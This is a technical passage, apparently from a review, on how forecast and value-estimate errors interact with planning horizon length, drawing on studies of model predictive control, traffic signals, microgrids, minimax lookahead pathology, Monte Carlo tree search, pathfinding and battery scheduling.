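*Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (Nguyen, 2025) tested these bounds on a simulated linear system with two state variables. Nguyen added random noise to the controller's forecasts and varied the horizon from 10 to 100 steps in runs of 100 steps. The main measure was regret, but Nguyen also recorded the per-step error, the distance between the controller's action and the action that perfect forecasts would have produced in the same state.

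With perfect forecasts, the per-step error fell exponentially as the horizon grew. With moderate noise in the disturbance forecasts, it fell at first and then levelled off. This matches the theory, because a longer horizon removes truncation error but cannot remove errors in the forecasts of the next few steps.

Nguyen then added noise to all the data the controller used, including the dynamics and costs. Weak noise gave a similar pattern, but when each number could be off by 0.2 or more, the controller diverged and its actions kept growing. Nguyen attributes this to errors in the predicted cost of acting, which can make some combinations of actions appear to have almost no cost, so the controller chooses enormous actions.

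This cannot be the full explanation at a noise level of 0.2, because every action would still appear to carry a clear penalty. Errors in the predicted dynamics may also have contributed. One of the numbers that determine how strongly an action moves the system falls to about 0.1 during a run, so noise of 0.2 can reverse its sign in the predictions and make the controller push in the wrong direction.

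Nguyen also trained a neural network to predict all the data. After 10 training steps, its errors made the controller diverge, with a regret of about 260 billion at a horizon of 100. After 20 training steps the regret was 46, and after 50,000 it was 0.08. The system was small and Nguyen tested it from a single starting state, so the noise level at which it diverged is weak evidence about other systems. The result is still consistent with the theory's limit on errors in dynamics and costs.

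### Traffic signals with frequent and rare updates

*Structure-free model-based predictive signal control* (Poelman, Hegyi and colleagues, 2023) uses a more realistic simulation to compare frequent replanning with carrying out whole plans. The controller operates the traffic lights at four neighbouring intersections, where a queue at one can block traffic at the previous one. Every 6 seconds, each intersection can give a green light to a different group of lanes. The controller predicts the queues over the next 60 seconds and looks for the sequence of green lights with the least total delay.

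The researchers first made the predictions almost perfect by giving all simulated drivers the same behaviour and providing the controller with each vehicle's turns in advance. They then gave the drivers different reaction times and speeds, and provided the controller with only the averages for driver behaviour, traffic and the share of vehicles turning each way. The table shows the average delay per vehicle over ten simulated traffic patterns.

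| Time between new plans | Almost perfect predictions | Predictions from averages | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 85 s | 105 s | 20 s |
| 60 seconds | 97 s | 142 s | 45 s |

When the controller replans every 60 seconds, it carries out each plan in full before making another. Prediction errors then cause more than twice as much extra delay as when it replans every 12 seconds. Even with almost perfect predictions, replanning only every 60 seconds adds 12 seconds of delay, because near the end of each plan the controller ignores the later effects of its decisions.

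Frequent updates did not remove the remaining 20 seconds. Poelman and colleagues attribute 85% of the loss to uncertainty about where individual vehicles would turn. Measuring the queues again corrects past errors, but it does not show which way the next vehicles will go.

Planning was worthwhile despite these errors. A controller that looked only 6 seconds ahead caused an average delay of 313 seconds, even with almost perfect predictions. The worst planner in the table, which had prediction errors and no updates during its plan, caused less than half that delay.

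The benefit of updating depends on accurate measurements, because replanning from a badly wrong state introduces a new error. When the controller's estimates of queue length were half the true value, more frequent updates no longer reduced the loss from prediction errors, and when the estimates were 50% too high, updating added further delay.

### Seventy-five minutes of a solar forecast

In *The Cost of Photovoltaic Forecasting Errors in Microgrid Control with Peak Pricing*, Schmitt, Rodemann and Adamy (2021) measured how far ahead an energy system's forecasts need to be accurate. They simulated an office building in Germany with solar panels, a battery and a gas-fired generator, using 30 days of real data. Every 15 minutes, the controller planned the next 24 hours. It had exact values for the building's electricity demand and the outdoor temperature, but relied on a commercial weather service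 to predict solar output.

Large forecast errors can be expensive because the building pays about €100 for each kilowatt of its highest draw from the grid. If clouds arrive when the battery is empty, just 15 minutes of high draw can raise this charge.

With perfect solar forecasts, the building's energy cost €21,980. With real forecasts, it cost €5,853 more if the controller used a forecast up to 65 minutes old for the current quarter of an hour, and €2,147 more if it used the exact solar output for that period. Using the exact output for this single quarter of an hour thus removed 63% of the extra cost.

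The researchers then removed the errors from more and more of the early steps of each forecast and left the real errors in the rest. Once the first 75 minutes were perfect, the errors in the remaining 22 hours and 45 minutes added no measurable cost.

The researchers kept the later forecasts in place, with the errors a weather service really makes, so the result does not mean that the controller could do without them. They also point out that the 75-minute figure probably depends on the equipment. It is much shorter than the 250 minutes the battery needs to charge and discharge completely.

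The loss from a given error also depended on the peak already on the bill. With a peak of 100 or 120 kilowatts and the current solar output known, costs rose roughly in proportion to the average forecast error, up to an error of about 143 kilowatts. Each additional kilowatt of peak draw costs the same, whereas the loss in the tank grows with the square of the error. If the building had already paid for a much higher peak, the same errors added no cost, because the generator alone could prevent a new peak.

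### Delayed and irreversible actions

The water tank, the traffic lights and the office building all allow quick corrections. Schmitt and colleagues expect that forecasts might need to be accurate for longer than 75 minutes if a generator must run for a minimum time once started.

A delay has a similar effect. Suppose that water takes three steps to flow from the pump to the tank. The controller must then base its action on the level it expects three steps from now, and any disturbance before then changes that level by its full amount. With q = 1, the forecasts for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps ahead all have a weight of 0.618. An error of 1 in the forecast for three steps ahead now raises the total penalty by 1 instead of 0.003.

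When actions are irreversible, the controller cannot undo a mistake after observing it. Suppose there is no delay, but the pump can only remove water. If the forecast wrongly predicts an inflow of 1 during the current step, the controller removes 0.62 and cannot put it back. Over ten steps, the resulting cost is 4.2 instead of 1.0. If the false forecast is for three steps ahead and the forecaster then withdraws it, the controller has removed only 0.03, and the lasting cost is about 0.001 per step. Distant errors still do little harm because the controller can respond to a distant forecast with a small action.

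Some irreversible actions are all-or-nothing. The agent with one stored unit cannot sell just part of it as a precaution. If it wrongly expects prices of 9 both tomorrow and on day three, it sells today for 10 and misses the actual day-three price of 20, even if it receives correct forecasts tomorrow.

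## Looking ahead with imperfect value estimates

A chess program can compute exactly which position follows each move, so its rollouts contain no errors. Its value estimates for the positions where its search stops can still be wrong. When value estimates are the only errors, looking further ahead lowers the limit on how much the agent can lose, but in some games deeper search leads to worse moves.

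### The lookahead bound

Suppose an agent has an exact world model and a value estimate that is off by at most ε in any state. It compares all plans of H steps, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. It gives each plan the score

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·v̂(s_H),

where v̂(s_H) is the value estimate for the final state.

The model predicts the H rewards and the final state correctly, so only the last term can be wrong, and discounting shrinks its error to at most γ^H·ε. The agent estimates Q for each first action as the highest score among the plans that start with it. Since each plan's score is off by at most γ^H·ε, the highest score is too.

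A single choice based on such estimates loses at most twice their largest error, which is 2γ^H·ε. The agent makes a new choice at every step and could lose this much each time. With discounting, these losses add up to at most

2γ^H·ε / (1−γ).

If the environment has no chance events, an agent that carries out all H steps before planning again has a total loss of at most 2γ^H·ε/(1−γ^H). The table shows both limits for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

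| Horizon H | Limit on loss, replanning at every step | Limit on loss, carrying out whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

For the replanning agent, looking about seven steps further ahead lowers the limit as much as halving the error in the value estimate does. This holds only if the world model is correct. If it is wrong, the predicted rewards and final state would also contain errors, which can grow as the agent looks further ahead.

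### A machine that never starts

Each additional step of lookahead lowers the bound on the loss, but the actual loss can rise. Suppose an agent can start a machine at any time without penalty, and the machine then earns 0.69 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, starting it immediately is worth 6.9. The value estimate is exact except that it is 1 too high for a machine that has run for nine steps and 1 too low for one that has run for ten.

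An agent with a horizon of 10 compares starting the machine now with starting it one step later. If it starts now, the plan ends with a machine that has run for ten steps, so the score is 0.349 too low. If it waits, the plan ends with a machine that has run for nine steps, so the score is 0.349 too high. Waiting reduces the plan's true value by 0.69, but the two errors raise its score by 0.697 relative to starting now, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison at every step, so it never starts the machine and loses 6.9, almost the most that the bound allows.

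With a horizon of 9 or 11, the agent would start the machine immediately and lose nothing. With a horizon of 10, it would wait only once and lose 0.69 if it carried out its whole plan. Replanning helped in the water tank because each measurement corrected a wrong forecast. Here the agent already knows what each action will do, so replanning only adds more points at which the value errors can change its choice.

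### Misjudged wins and losses

In a two-player game, the program must also allow for its opponent's replies. The standard method, minimax, scores the positions where the search stops, then works backwards, taking the highest score among the available moves on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Around 1980, several researchers found that deeper minimax search could lead to worse decisions, an effect now called lookahead pathology.

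For example, suppose the opponent is about to move and has two options, each leading to a position, or leaf, that is either a win or a loss for the program. The opponent will choose a loss for the program if there is one, so the program wins only if both leaves are wins. Suppose also that the program misjudges each leaf with probability 0.1, independently of the other.

| True leaves | True result | Errors that lead to the wrong result | Probability |
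|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | Win | At least one leaf misjudged | 0.19 |
| One win, one loss | Loss | Only the losing leaf misjudged | 0.09 |
| Two losses | Loss | Both leaves misjudged | 0.01 |

The average error depends on how common each case is. If wins and losses are scattered at random, in the proportion that gives the player to move the same chance of winning at every level, the three cases make up 38%, 47% and 15% of positions, and the average error probability is 11.7%, up from 10% at the leaves. One level further back, where the program chooses between two such positions, the average rises to 14.1%.

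In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) derives the increase for games with any number of moves per position. If errors are rare, each level of search multiplies the error rate by 1.24 with two moves per position and by 2.82 with forty. With forty moves, an error rate of 0.1% would rise to about 2% after three levels.

This is consistent with the lookahead bound, which limits the size of the loss but does not guarantee a better choice at every depth. Taking the highest or lowest score never increases the largest possible error. But when a program can mistake a win for a loss, the largest possible error is already the entire value of the game, so the bound guarantees nothing. In Beal's calculation, errors become more frequent as depth increases. Also, most games count a win the same whenever it comes, which corresponds to γ = 1, so the factor γ^H does not shrink.

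### Pearl's game

Beal's calculation concerns misjudged positions, which do not always lead to wrong moves. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) measured the quality of the moves themselves in a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The game starts with a board of random ones and zeros. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other player does the same horizontally, and they continue taking turns until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square is a one and loses if it is a zero.

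The program scored a board by counting its ones, a reasonable estimate that becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Nau calculated how often the program would find the right move when one of its two moves won and the other lost.

Nau then changed only how the board was filled. In this second game, which he called incremental, a coin toss assigns +1 or −1 to every possible move. A square contains a one if the numbers on the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Squares reached by mostly the same moves share most of these numbers, so they tend to have the same value. He estimated the results for this game from 3,200 simulated games of each length. The table shows how often the program chose correctly with 14 moves left.

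| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a 12-move search was practically no better than tossing a coin, even though it scored boards much closer to the end of the game than a one-move search did. At depth 13, the program chose perfectly because it could work out the result exactly. In the incremental game, the same scoring rule became more useful with depth, so the scoring rule alone does not explain the pathology.

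### Why chess largely escapes

In the incremental game, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Beal reached a similar explanation by adding clusters to his model, so that all the moves from some positions lead to the same result. With 16 moves per position, deeper search reduced errors once the share of such positions exceeded about 0.3.

The two-leaf example shows why clusters help. Suppose the opponent's two moves always lead to leaves of the same value. The program then misjudges wins with probability 0.19 and losses with probability 0.01. One level further back, suppose the program's own two moves also lead to positions of equal value. It then mistakes a win for a loss only if it misjudges both positions (probability 0.036), and a loss for a win if it misjudges either (probability 0.020). Both figures are well below the original 0.1. If every move led to the same value, neither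 player would have a meaningful choice, so a real game can have only partial clusters.

Beal checked for clusters in a chess ending with a king and pawn against a lone king, where the true result of every position is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all moves led to the same result in 17,773 of about 20,600 positions. Placing the results at random would have produced about 5,000 such positions. Depending on the pawn's file, the estimated share of clusters was between 0.7 and 0.8, far above the threshold in his model. But this ending is very simple, and positions with more pieces may have weaker clusters.

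In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought the competing explanations together. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises their results as showing that pathology is strongest when positions have many moves, nearby positions have dissimilar values and the scoring rule uses few distinct scores. More moves give the program more chances to misjudge one that matters. Coarse scores leave many moves tied, and if the only scores are win and loss, every error is as large as possible. In *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, Luštrek (2004) gave positions real-number values instead, and the pathology usually disappeared.

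Chess has many moves per position, which should make pathology worse, but it also has fine-grained scores, and its positions usually change only gradually from one to the next. Deeper search may also help for another reason. Beal reports that minimax can improve play even when the scores are random numbers. The highest of many random numbers is usually higher than the highest of a few, so the search probably favours positions where the program has many moves, and in chess such positions are often good.

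Several studies have found a strong link between deeper search and better play, according to Aske Plaat's doctoral thesis, *Research Re: Search & Re-search* (1996). But searching deeper can also lead to worse decisions, an effect called pathology. Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They found pathological situations in all three games and concluded that pathology was more common than people had thought.

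### Recognising forced wins

Real games also contain positions whose result a program can determine before the end of the game. In chess, a search may find a checkmate after only a few moves, so it doesn't need to estimate that position's value. Abramson (1985) calls such positions traps in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*. He cites Pearl's finding that the accuracy of the scores must improve by more than 50% with every level of search to avoid pathology. The accuracy of ordinary scoring rules doesn't improve that fast, but a deeper search finds more traps, and their exact values can make up for the errors that minimax amplifies.

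Abramson tested this idea on Pearl's game, where all games have the same length and the usual scoring rule identifies a win only at the last square. He wrote a second rule that also checks for forced wins on larger boards. For example, if a row is all ones, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row until the end. The new rule gives a board the highest possible score if it has a row or main diagonal of ones, and the lowest possible score if it has a column of zeros. It scores all other boards by counting ones, as before.

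For each board size, one player looked only at the next move while the other searched to increasing depths. They played the same 100 random games at each depth with each rule. The new rule avoided pathology in every case where the original rule produced it. It also helped in games that were not pathological. In a 12-move game, the player who cut horizontally and searched deeply won 66 of 100 games with the original rule and 90 with the new one.

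Some of those extra wins may have come from a bias in the rule. Both players used the same rule, but the diagonal pattern guarantees a win only for the horizontal player. This bias less easily explains why the decline with depth disappeared. Still, Abramson tested only a few board sizes, and he notes that experiments cannot prove a scoring rule will never cause pathology.

Changing how the program combines scores can also help. Minimax treats every score as exact. Abramson reports that earlier researchers had removed all observed pathologies by treating the scores as probabilities of winning and multiplying them. In the two-leaf example, if each leaf had a 90% chance of being a win, the program would then calculate an 81% chance of winning instead of treating the win as certain.

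### Monte Carlo tree search

Many modern programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested its most popular version, UCT, which builds a search tree one position at a time. In each iteration, UCT moves down the tree by choosing moves with a high average score so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. It then scores the new position and includes that score in the average of every position on the path to it.

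The researchers generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one of the players. When the player to move has a winning position, one move is guaranteed to preserve the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move preserves the win, to 1, where only one does.

To make the scoring errors in their artificial games realistic, Nguyen and Ramanujan took about 100,000 chess positions from random play and about 100,000 from strong play. They recorded the score the chess program Stockfish gave each position without searching, then used a deep Stockfish search to classify the position as a win or a loss. They drew the artificial games' scores from the distributions of no-search scores for won and lost positions.

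The main experiment used 50-move games with critical rates of 0.9 and 1, and varied the number of moves per position, the scoring distribution and the exploration bonus. For each combination, UCT chose the first move in 500 games, using between 10 and 100,000 iterations. The researchers compared its accuracy after more iterations with its accuracy after 10.

At a critical rate of 1, longer search reduced accuracy in every combination. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large bonus for exploration, and it almost disappeared in additional tests at 0.5. Minimax was also susceptible, especially at rates of 0.7 or more. A high critical rate means that neighbouring positions often have opposite values, which fits the earlier explanation. However, the fine-grained scores did not prevent pathology.

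The averaging in UCT can cause pathology even if every score is correct. Suppose each position has two moves, the critical rate is 1, and the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one. Three moves after the choice, 75% of the positions that can follow the winning move are wins for the program, compared with 62.5% of those that can follow the losing move. The difference halves with each further move and is only 0.1 percentage points ten moves after the choice. If UCT explores all positions evenly, the averages for the two moves therefore become almost equal as the search deepens. Minimax would still find the winning move, because the scores are correct.

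Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens when the exploration bonus is large enough. For 10,000 iterations, their proof requires an exploration constant of about 233,000, although the scores lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, which are therefore more relevant to practice, they often found pathology with much smaller constants.

The experiments do not show that UCT becomes worse at chess when it searches longer. Each artificial game had the same critical rate throughout, but the rate varied across chess positions. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions in the study had rates above 0.9, and many others had low rates. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, although the researchers could test only small versions of it. They recommend plotting accuracy against search time before using UCT in a new application.

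### Finding a path across a map

Pathology can also occur without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied an agent finding its way across maps from a commercial computer game. The agent examines all squares up to d moves away and estimates the remaining distance from the outermost ones as if there were no obstacles. It walks to the outermost square with the shortest estimated total route and searches again from there. If a search shows that the estimate for its current square was too low, the agent raises that estimate, which eventually leads it out of dead ends.

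The researchers generated 1,000 problems on five maps and solved each at every depth from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, increasing the depth by one made the route longer at least once. This criterion is lenient because each problem has nine chances to meet it. Most problems had two or three such increases, and only 4.2% had five or more.

Individual decisions were pathological much less often. Luštrek and Bulitko tested every square on the maps without letting the agent correct its estimates. The agent chose a best move at some search depth and a worse one at the next greater depth on only 3.9% of the squares. Most of the pathology therefore had to come from how the agent searched over a whole journey.

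One reason was that an agent with depth d searched only once every d moves. Deeper searches were larger but less frequent, so they helped less than their depth suggests. When the agent searched after every move, the share of problems in which searching deeper sometimes led to a longer route fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. Frequent replanning reduced pathology here, although it caused nearly all the loss in the machine example.

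The corrected estimates also helped shallow searches more than deep ones, which narrowed the gap between them. To test this, the researchers let the agent travel as usual but judged the moves it would have chosen with the original estimates. The share of problems in which searching deeper led to a higher proportion of wrong moves fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.

Luštrek and Bulitko also blame the optimistic distance estimates. Ignoring obstacles can make a route seem too short but never too long, so the square with the lowest estimate is often one with an especially large error. A deeper search compares more squares and is more likely to find such a square, as in the optimizer's curse. Luštrek and Bulitko expect less pathology from estimates that are always too high, because the lowest such estimate is likely to be among the most accurate.

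## When a longer planning horizon makes an agent more fragile

A designer who distrusts an agent's predictions may want it to plan fewer steps ahead. The argument for a shorter horizon has four premises: a longer horizon adds more predictions to the plan, the later predictions are less accurate, they change the agent's current action, and the decision loss they cause exceeds the truncation loss that the longer horizon avoids. Each premise holds in some tasks and fails in others.

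### Do more predictions enter the plan?

A short plan often depends on as much prediction as a long one, so a longer horizon doesn't necessarily make an agent more fragile. A planner that stops after five steps and scores the final state with a value estimate is still predicting everything that follows. With a longer horizon, the world model replaces the value estimate for part of that prediction, which helps if the world model is the more accurate of the two. Ni and colleagues found such a case, in which agents trained on short rollouts relied heavily on an inflated value estimate. If the world model is exact, the lookahead bound falls with every added step.

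The premise fits planners without a value estimate better, such as the battery controller of de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues. With a shorter horizon, this controller relies less on uncertain price forecasts but more on the false assumption that energy left in the battery when the plan ends has no value.

### Are the later predictions worse?

Predictions usually get worse the further ahead they look, but how quickly varies a great deal. Gonzalez, Bang and colleagues, in *Learning Adaptive Horizon Maps Based on Error Forecast for Model Predictive Control* (2023), assume that the error of an external forecast k steps ahead is at most a·k^α, where a scales this limit and α sets how fast it grows. The limit grows in proportion to k if α = 1, and its growth slows as k increases if α is smaller. The errors of a forecaster they trained on records of Uber pick-ups in New York increased with the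 horizon at first and then levelled off.

World models differ in the same way. *HaM-World* compares its model with an earlier one, TD-MPC2, on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The squared error of *HaM-World*'s rollouts rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20. TD-MPC2's predictions were already poor after 3 steps, with an error of 3.48, but the error rose only to 3.90 after 20. The two models represent states with different features, so their errors are not strictly comparable.

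A prediction error that barely grows does not show that an agent plans well. In 600 situations from four tasks, *HaM-World*'s model and TD-MPC2 scored the same 64 action sequences from the same starting state. *HaM-World*'s model ranked the sequence that was actually best first in 33% of cases, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2.

Long plans can do harm even if the later predictions are as accurate as the early ones, because each added step brings its own error. The case against long horizons is stronger if the later predictions are less accurate.

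### Do later predictions change the present action?

In the water tank, a forecast for ten steps ahead had almost no weight when the controller could correct deviations quickly. For energy storage, *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for when later prices stop mattering. It considers an operator who plans over several days, commits to the schedule for the first day and then plans again. The test computes the best schedule twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end of the planning horizon and once with it as full as possible. If both schedules leave the same charge at the end of the first day, the first day's schedule is optimal whatever prices follow the planning horizon. If the two cannot be made to agree, a different first-day schedule would be better under some later prices.

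An operator can run this test on forecast prices. If a horizon passes the test and the forecasts within it are correct, the first day's schedule is right even if the forecasts for all later hours are completely wrong.

Prat and colleagues applied the test to three months of Danish electricity prices. A store that takes 12 hours to fill and 9 to empty often needed a horizon of more than 48 hours to pass. A store about five times slower always needed well over 48 hours, and the longest horizon in the study was 410 hours. The required length changed considerably from day to day. It was longer for less efficient stores and shorter for stores that leak, because leakage reduces the value of holding energy for later.

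Sometimes no planning horizon is long enough to settle today's decision. Suppose an energy store returns 81% of the energy put into it, the price today is 100, and every later price lies between 81 and 100. Selling now and buying the energy back later loses money, and so does waiting to sell. Whether to sell today then depends on how much charge the operator wants at the end of the plan, however far away that is.

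Despite these results, a battery controller may not need to forecast prices for two weeks. A horizon passes the test only if no possible future could change the first day's schedule, and one that fails may still lose the operator little money. If prices are never negative and the operator makes all later decisions correctly, the loss from a wrong first day is at most the revenue given up that day plus the value, at the highest possible price, of the possible shortfall in stored charge. Committing to a full day also makes the test harder to pass. An operator who replans every three hours would never need a longer horizon than one who commits to 24 hours.

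### Does the added loss exceed the loss avoided?

The other premises explain how a longer horizon could do harm, and this one decides whether it does. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that the truncation loss starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% with each step of the horizon, and that the decision loss equals the bound from the state-error recursion. The total loss is then

10·0.9^H + ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

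where ε is the one-step error and L is the factor by which the dynamics stretch differences between states.

| Horizon H | L = 1.1, ε = 0.1 | L = 1.1, ε = 0.3 | L = 0.9, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 49.8 | 1.4 |

With L = 1.1, the best horizon is 12 steps when the error is 0.1, and 6 or 7 steps (nearly tied) when the error is 0.3. With L = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, every added step lowers the loss.

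Adding one step to a plan of H steps removes a truncation loss of 0.9^H and adds a decision loss of εL^H. The extra step pays as long as

(L/0.9)^H < 1/ε.

With L = 1.1, the left side grows by 22% per step, so it soon exceeds 1/ε even when ε is small. Cutting the model's error tenfold, to 0.01, raises the best horizon only from 12 to 23. With L = 0.9, the left side is always 1, so every extra step helps if ε is below 1.

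The formula also shows that a more fragile planner can still perform better. With L = 1.1, raising the one-step error by 0.1 increases a 12-step planner's total loss by 2.1 and a 6-step planner's by 0.8. The 12-step planner is always more sensitive, but its total loss is lower when the one-step error is below 0.18. Below that threshold, an operator who chose the shorter horizon because it is less sensitive would get a lower return.

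The formula relies on the other three premises. One is that the error at the end of the plan counts in full, although an agent that replans may get better predictions before it reaches that point. Suppose instead that the error added at step H counts only ρ^H as much, with ρ below 1. This has the same effect as multiplying L by ρ. In the water tank, forecast weights faded at rates of 0.382 and 0.905. Using these rates as ρ reduces an L of 1.1 to 0.42 and just under 1, respectively. At the first rate no horizon is too long, and at the second the best horizon for an error of 0.1 is 23 steps instead of 12.

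### Planning with a smaller discount factor

An agent can also shorten its planning horizon gradually, by using a smaller discount factor to plan than its operator uses to judge the results. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that know the rewards but estimate the transition probabilities from data. It shows that when data is limited, planning with a smaller discount factor can bring a higher return, even when that return is calculated with the operator's larger one.

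For example, suppose machine A earns 1 per step and machine B earns 0.5. Both have a 5% chance of breaking permanently at each step, and the true discount factor is 0.99, so A is worth 16.8 and B is worth 8.4. The agent knows A's risk but has watched B for only 10 steps. There is a 60% chance that it has seen no breakdown, in which case it concludes that B never breaks.

If the agent then plans with a discount factor of 0.99, it values B at 50, chooses it and loses 8.4. If it plans with 0.9, it values B at 5.0 and A at 6.9, so it chooses A. The average loss over everything the agent might have observed in those 10 steps is 5.0 with the true discount factor of 0.99 and zero with 0.9.

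The advantage disappears as data accumulate. After 100 observed steps, the average loss with the true discount factor is only 0.3. The smaller discount factor can also cause a large loss. If B really never breaks, it is worth 50, but an agent that plans with 0.9 still chooses A and loses 33.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that has one term for each side of this trade-off. Let γ_e be the true discount factor and γ the smaller one used for planning. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent have n observations of each action in each state. With a probability of at least 95%, the loss is at most

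[1/(1−γ_e) − 1/(1−γ)] + [2/(1−γ)²] · √(ln(40·S·A·N_γ) / (2n)).

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and N_γ is the number of candidate policies, which is explained below. The first term limits the truncation loss and is zero when γ equals γ_e. The second term limits the decision loss caused by errors in the estimated probabilities. It contains the factor of two from the earlier limit on decision loss and, like the simulation lemma, the square of the effective horizon. A smaller γ raises the first term and lowers the second.

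A policy counts as a candidate if some set of transition probabilities would make it the best, given the known rewards and γ. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the data cannot influence the choice and (barring ties) there is one candidate. The same is true in the machine example for any γ below 0.5, because machine A is then worth at least 1 even if it breaks immediately, and B is worth less than 1 even if it never breaks. As γ rises, the set of candidates can grow, and Jiang and colleagues prove that it never shrinks.

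When an agent chooses among more policies, chance patterns in the data are more likely to make a poor one look best. Statisticians call this overfitting. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that it involves policies instead of plans. A smaller discount factor protects the agent by ruling out policies that look good only because of uncertain events far in the future.

The limit explains the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing a discount factor. One example is a task with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, where all 1,024 deterministic policies are candidates. With 10,000 observations of each action in each state, the limit is lowest at γ ≈ 0.90, where it still allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100. If the number of candidates stays fixed, the effective horizon at which the limit is lowest grows with the square root of the amount of data,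 so doubling that horizon takes four times as many observations.

### The best horizon for a battery

The battery study measured the trade-off by comparing revenue at many horizons. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues built nine price series, some modelled on Estonia's day-ahead market, which sets prices for the following day, and its balancing market, where grid operators buy energy at short notice. They combined each series with six batteries and five levels of forecast error, with errors that persisted from hour to hour. Level 1 roughly matched the errors of real day-ahead forecasts over 24 hours, and level 10 those of balancing-market forecasts.

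This gave 270 combinations, which the researchers tested at horizons of up to 36 hours. The paper reports 45 horizons, but its total of 8,910 runs implies 33 per combination. The table shows the horizon, in hours, that earned the most revenue for the most realistic of the day-ahead series. A "4-hour" battery takes about four hours to charge or discharge fully.

| Battery | Error level 0.1 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 10 |
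|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2-hour | 11 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 4-hour | 26 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 6-hour | 29 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

Larger forecast errors shortened the best planning horizon for every battery, though not every increase in error did so. The horizon shortened most for slow batteries. With nearly perfect forecasts, they could use prices more than a day ahead, but with the worst forecasts, their best horizon was hardly longer than a fast battery's.

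Some of the long horizons in the table were barely better than shorter or longer ones. At level 1, the 4-hour battery earned practically as much with a 14-hour horizon as with the best one of 19 hours, and longer horizons reduced earnings by at most 0.2%. The study also used only two weeks of prices and one random draw of the forecast errors, so small reversals such as the 2-hour battery's move from 8 to 9 hours could be due to chance.

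A horizon can also be too short. For fast batteries with large forecast errors, revenue rose steeply as the horizon lengthened toward its best value, so an operator who set the horizon slightly too short could lose a substantial part of that revenue.

Real forecasts and prices from the two markets show more clearly when long horizons are dangerous. The researchers took the horizon that earned the most revenue and measured how much less the worst of the longer horizons earned.

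| Battery | Day-ahead: best horizon | Day-ahead: largest loss beyond it | Balancing: best horizon | Balancing: largest loss beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
| 2-hour | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4-hour | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6-hour | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

The batteries and the planning method were the same in both markets. Too long a horizon reduced revenue by at most 9% in the day-ahead market, but in the balancing market it could reduce the 2-hour battery's revenue by more than three quarters. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the difference to the forecasts, since balancing-market forecasts become inaccurate within a few hours and stay poor, while day-ahead forecasts keep much of their accuracy. This would also explain why the 6-hour battery's best day-ahead horizon was 18 hours with real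 data but only 9 in the simulation, where forecasts deteriorated steadily. However, prices also differed between the markets, and the study ignored the balancing market's trading rules.

The same forecast error did more harm when prices varied less. In a smoother version of the day-ahead series, with errors at level 1, the 4-hour battery lost 30% of its revenue when the horizon was extended beyond the best length. At the same market price, buying cost over 20% more than selling brought in, so a trade was profitable only if the price rose enough to cover that gap. When most price differences are close to the gap, a small forecast error can make a profitable trade look like a loss, or the reverse. These decisions have small action margins, and a longer horizon gives the controller more of them to get wrong.

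### Longer plans with a learned world model

The horizon tests in *HaM-World* show the same trade-off with a learned world model. Unlike the battery controller, this planner scores the final state of each plan with a value estimate. The table shows the average return on the four tasks and, in the last column, the squared error of a 20-step rollout.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Rollout error after 20 steps |
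|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 7.30 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 9.45 |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 14.05 |
| Spinning an object | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 11.55 |

The best horizon was longer in the two tasks with smaller rollout errors, as the stylised formula predicts. Four tasks are too few to confirm the pattern, and the errors are only roughly comparable because each task has its own model and features.

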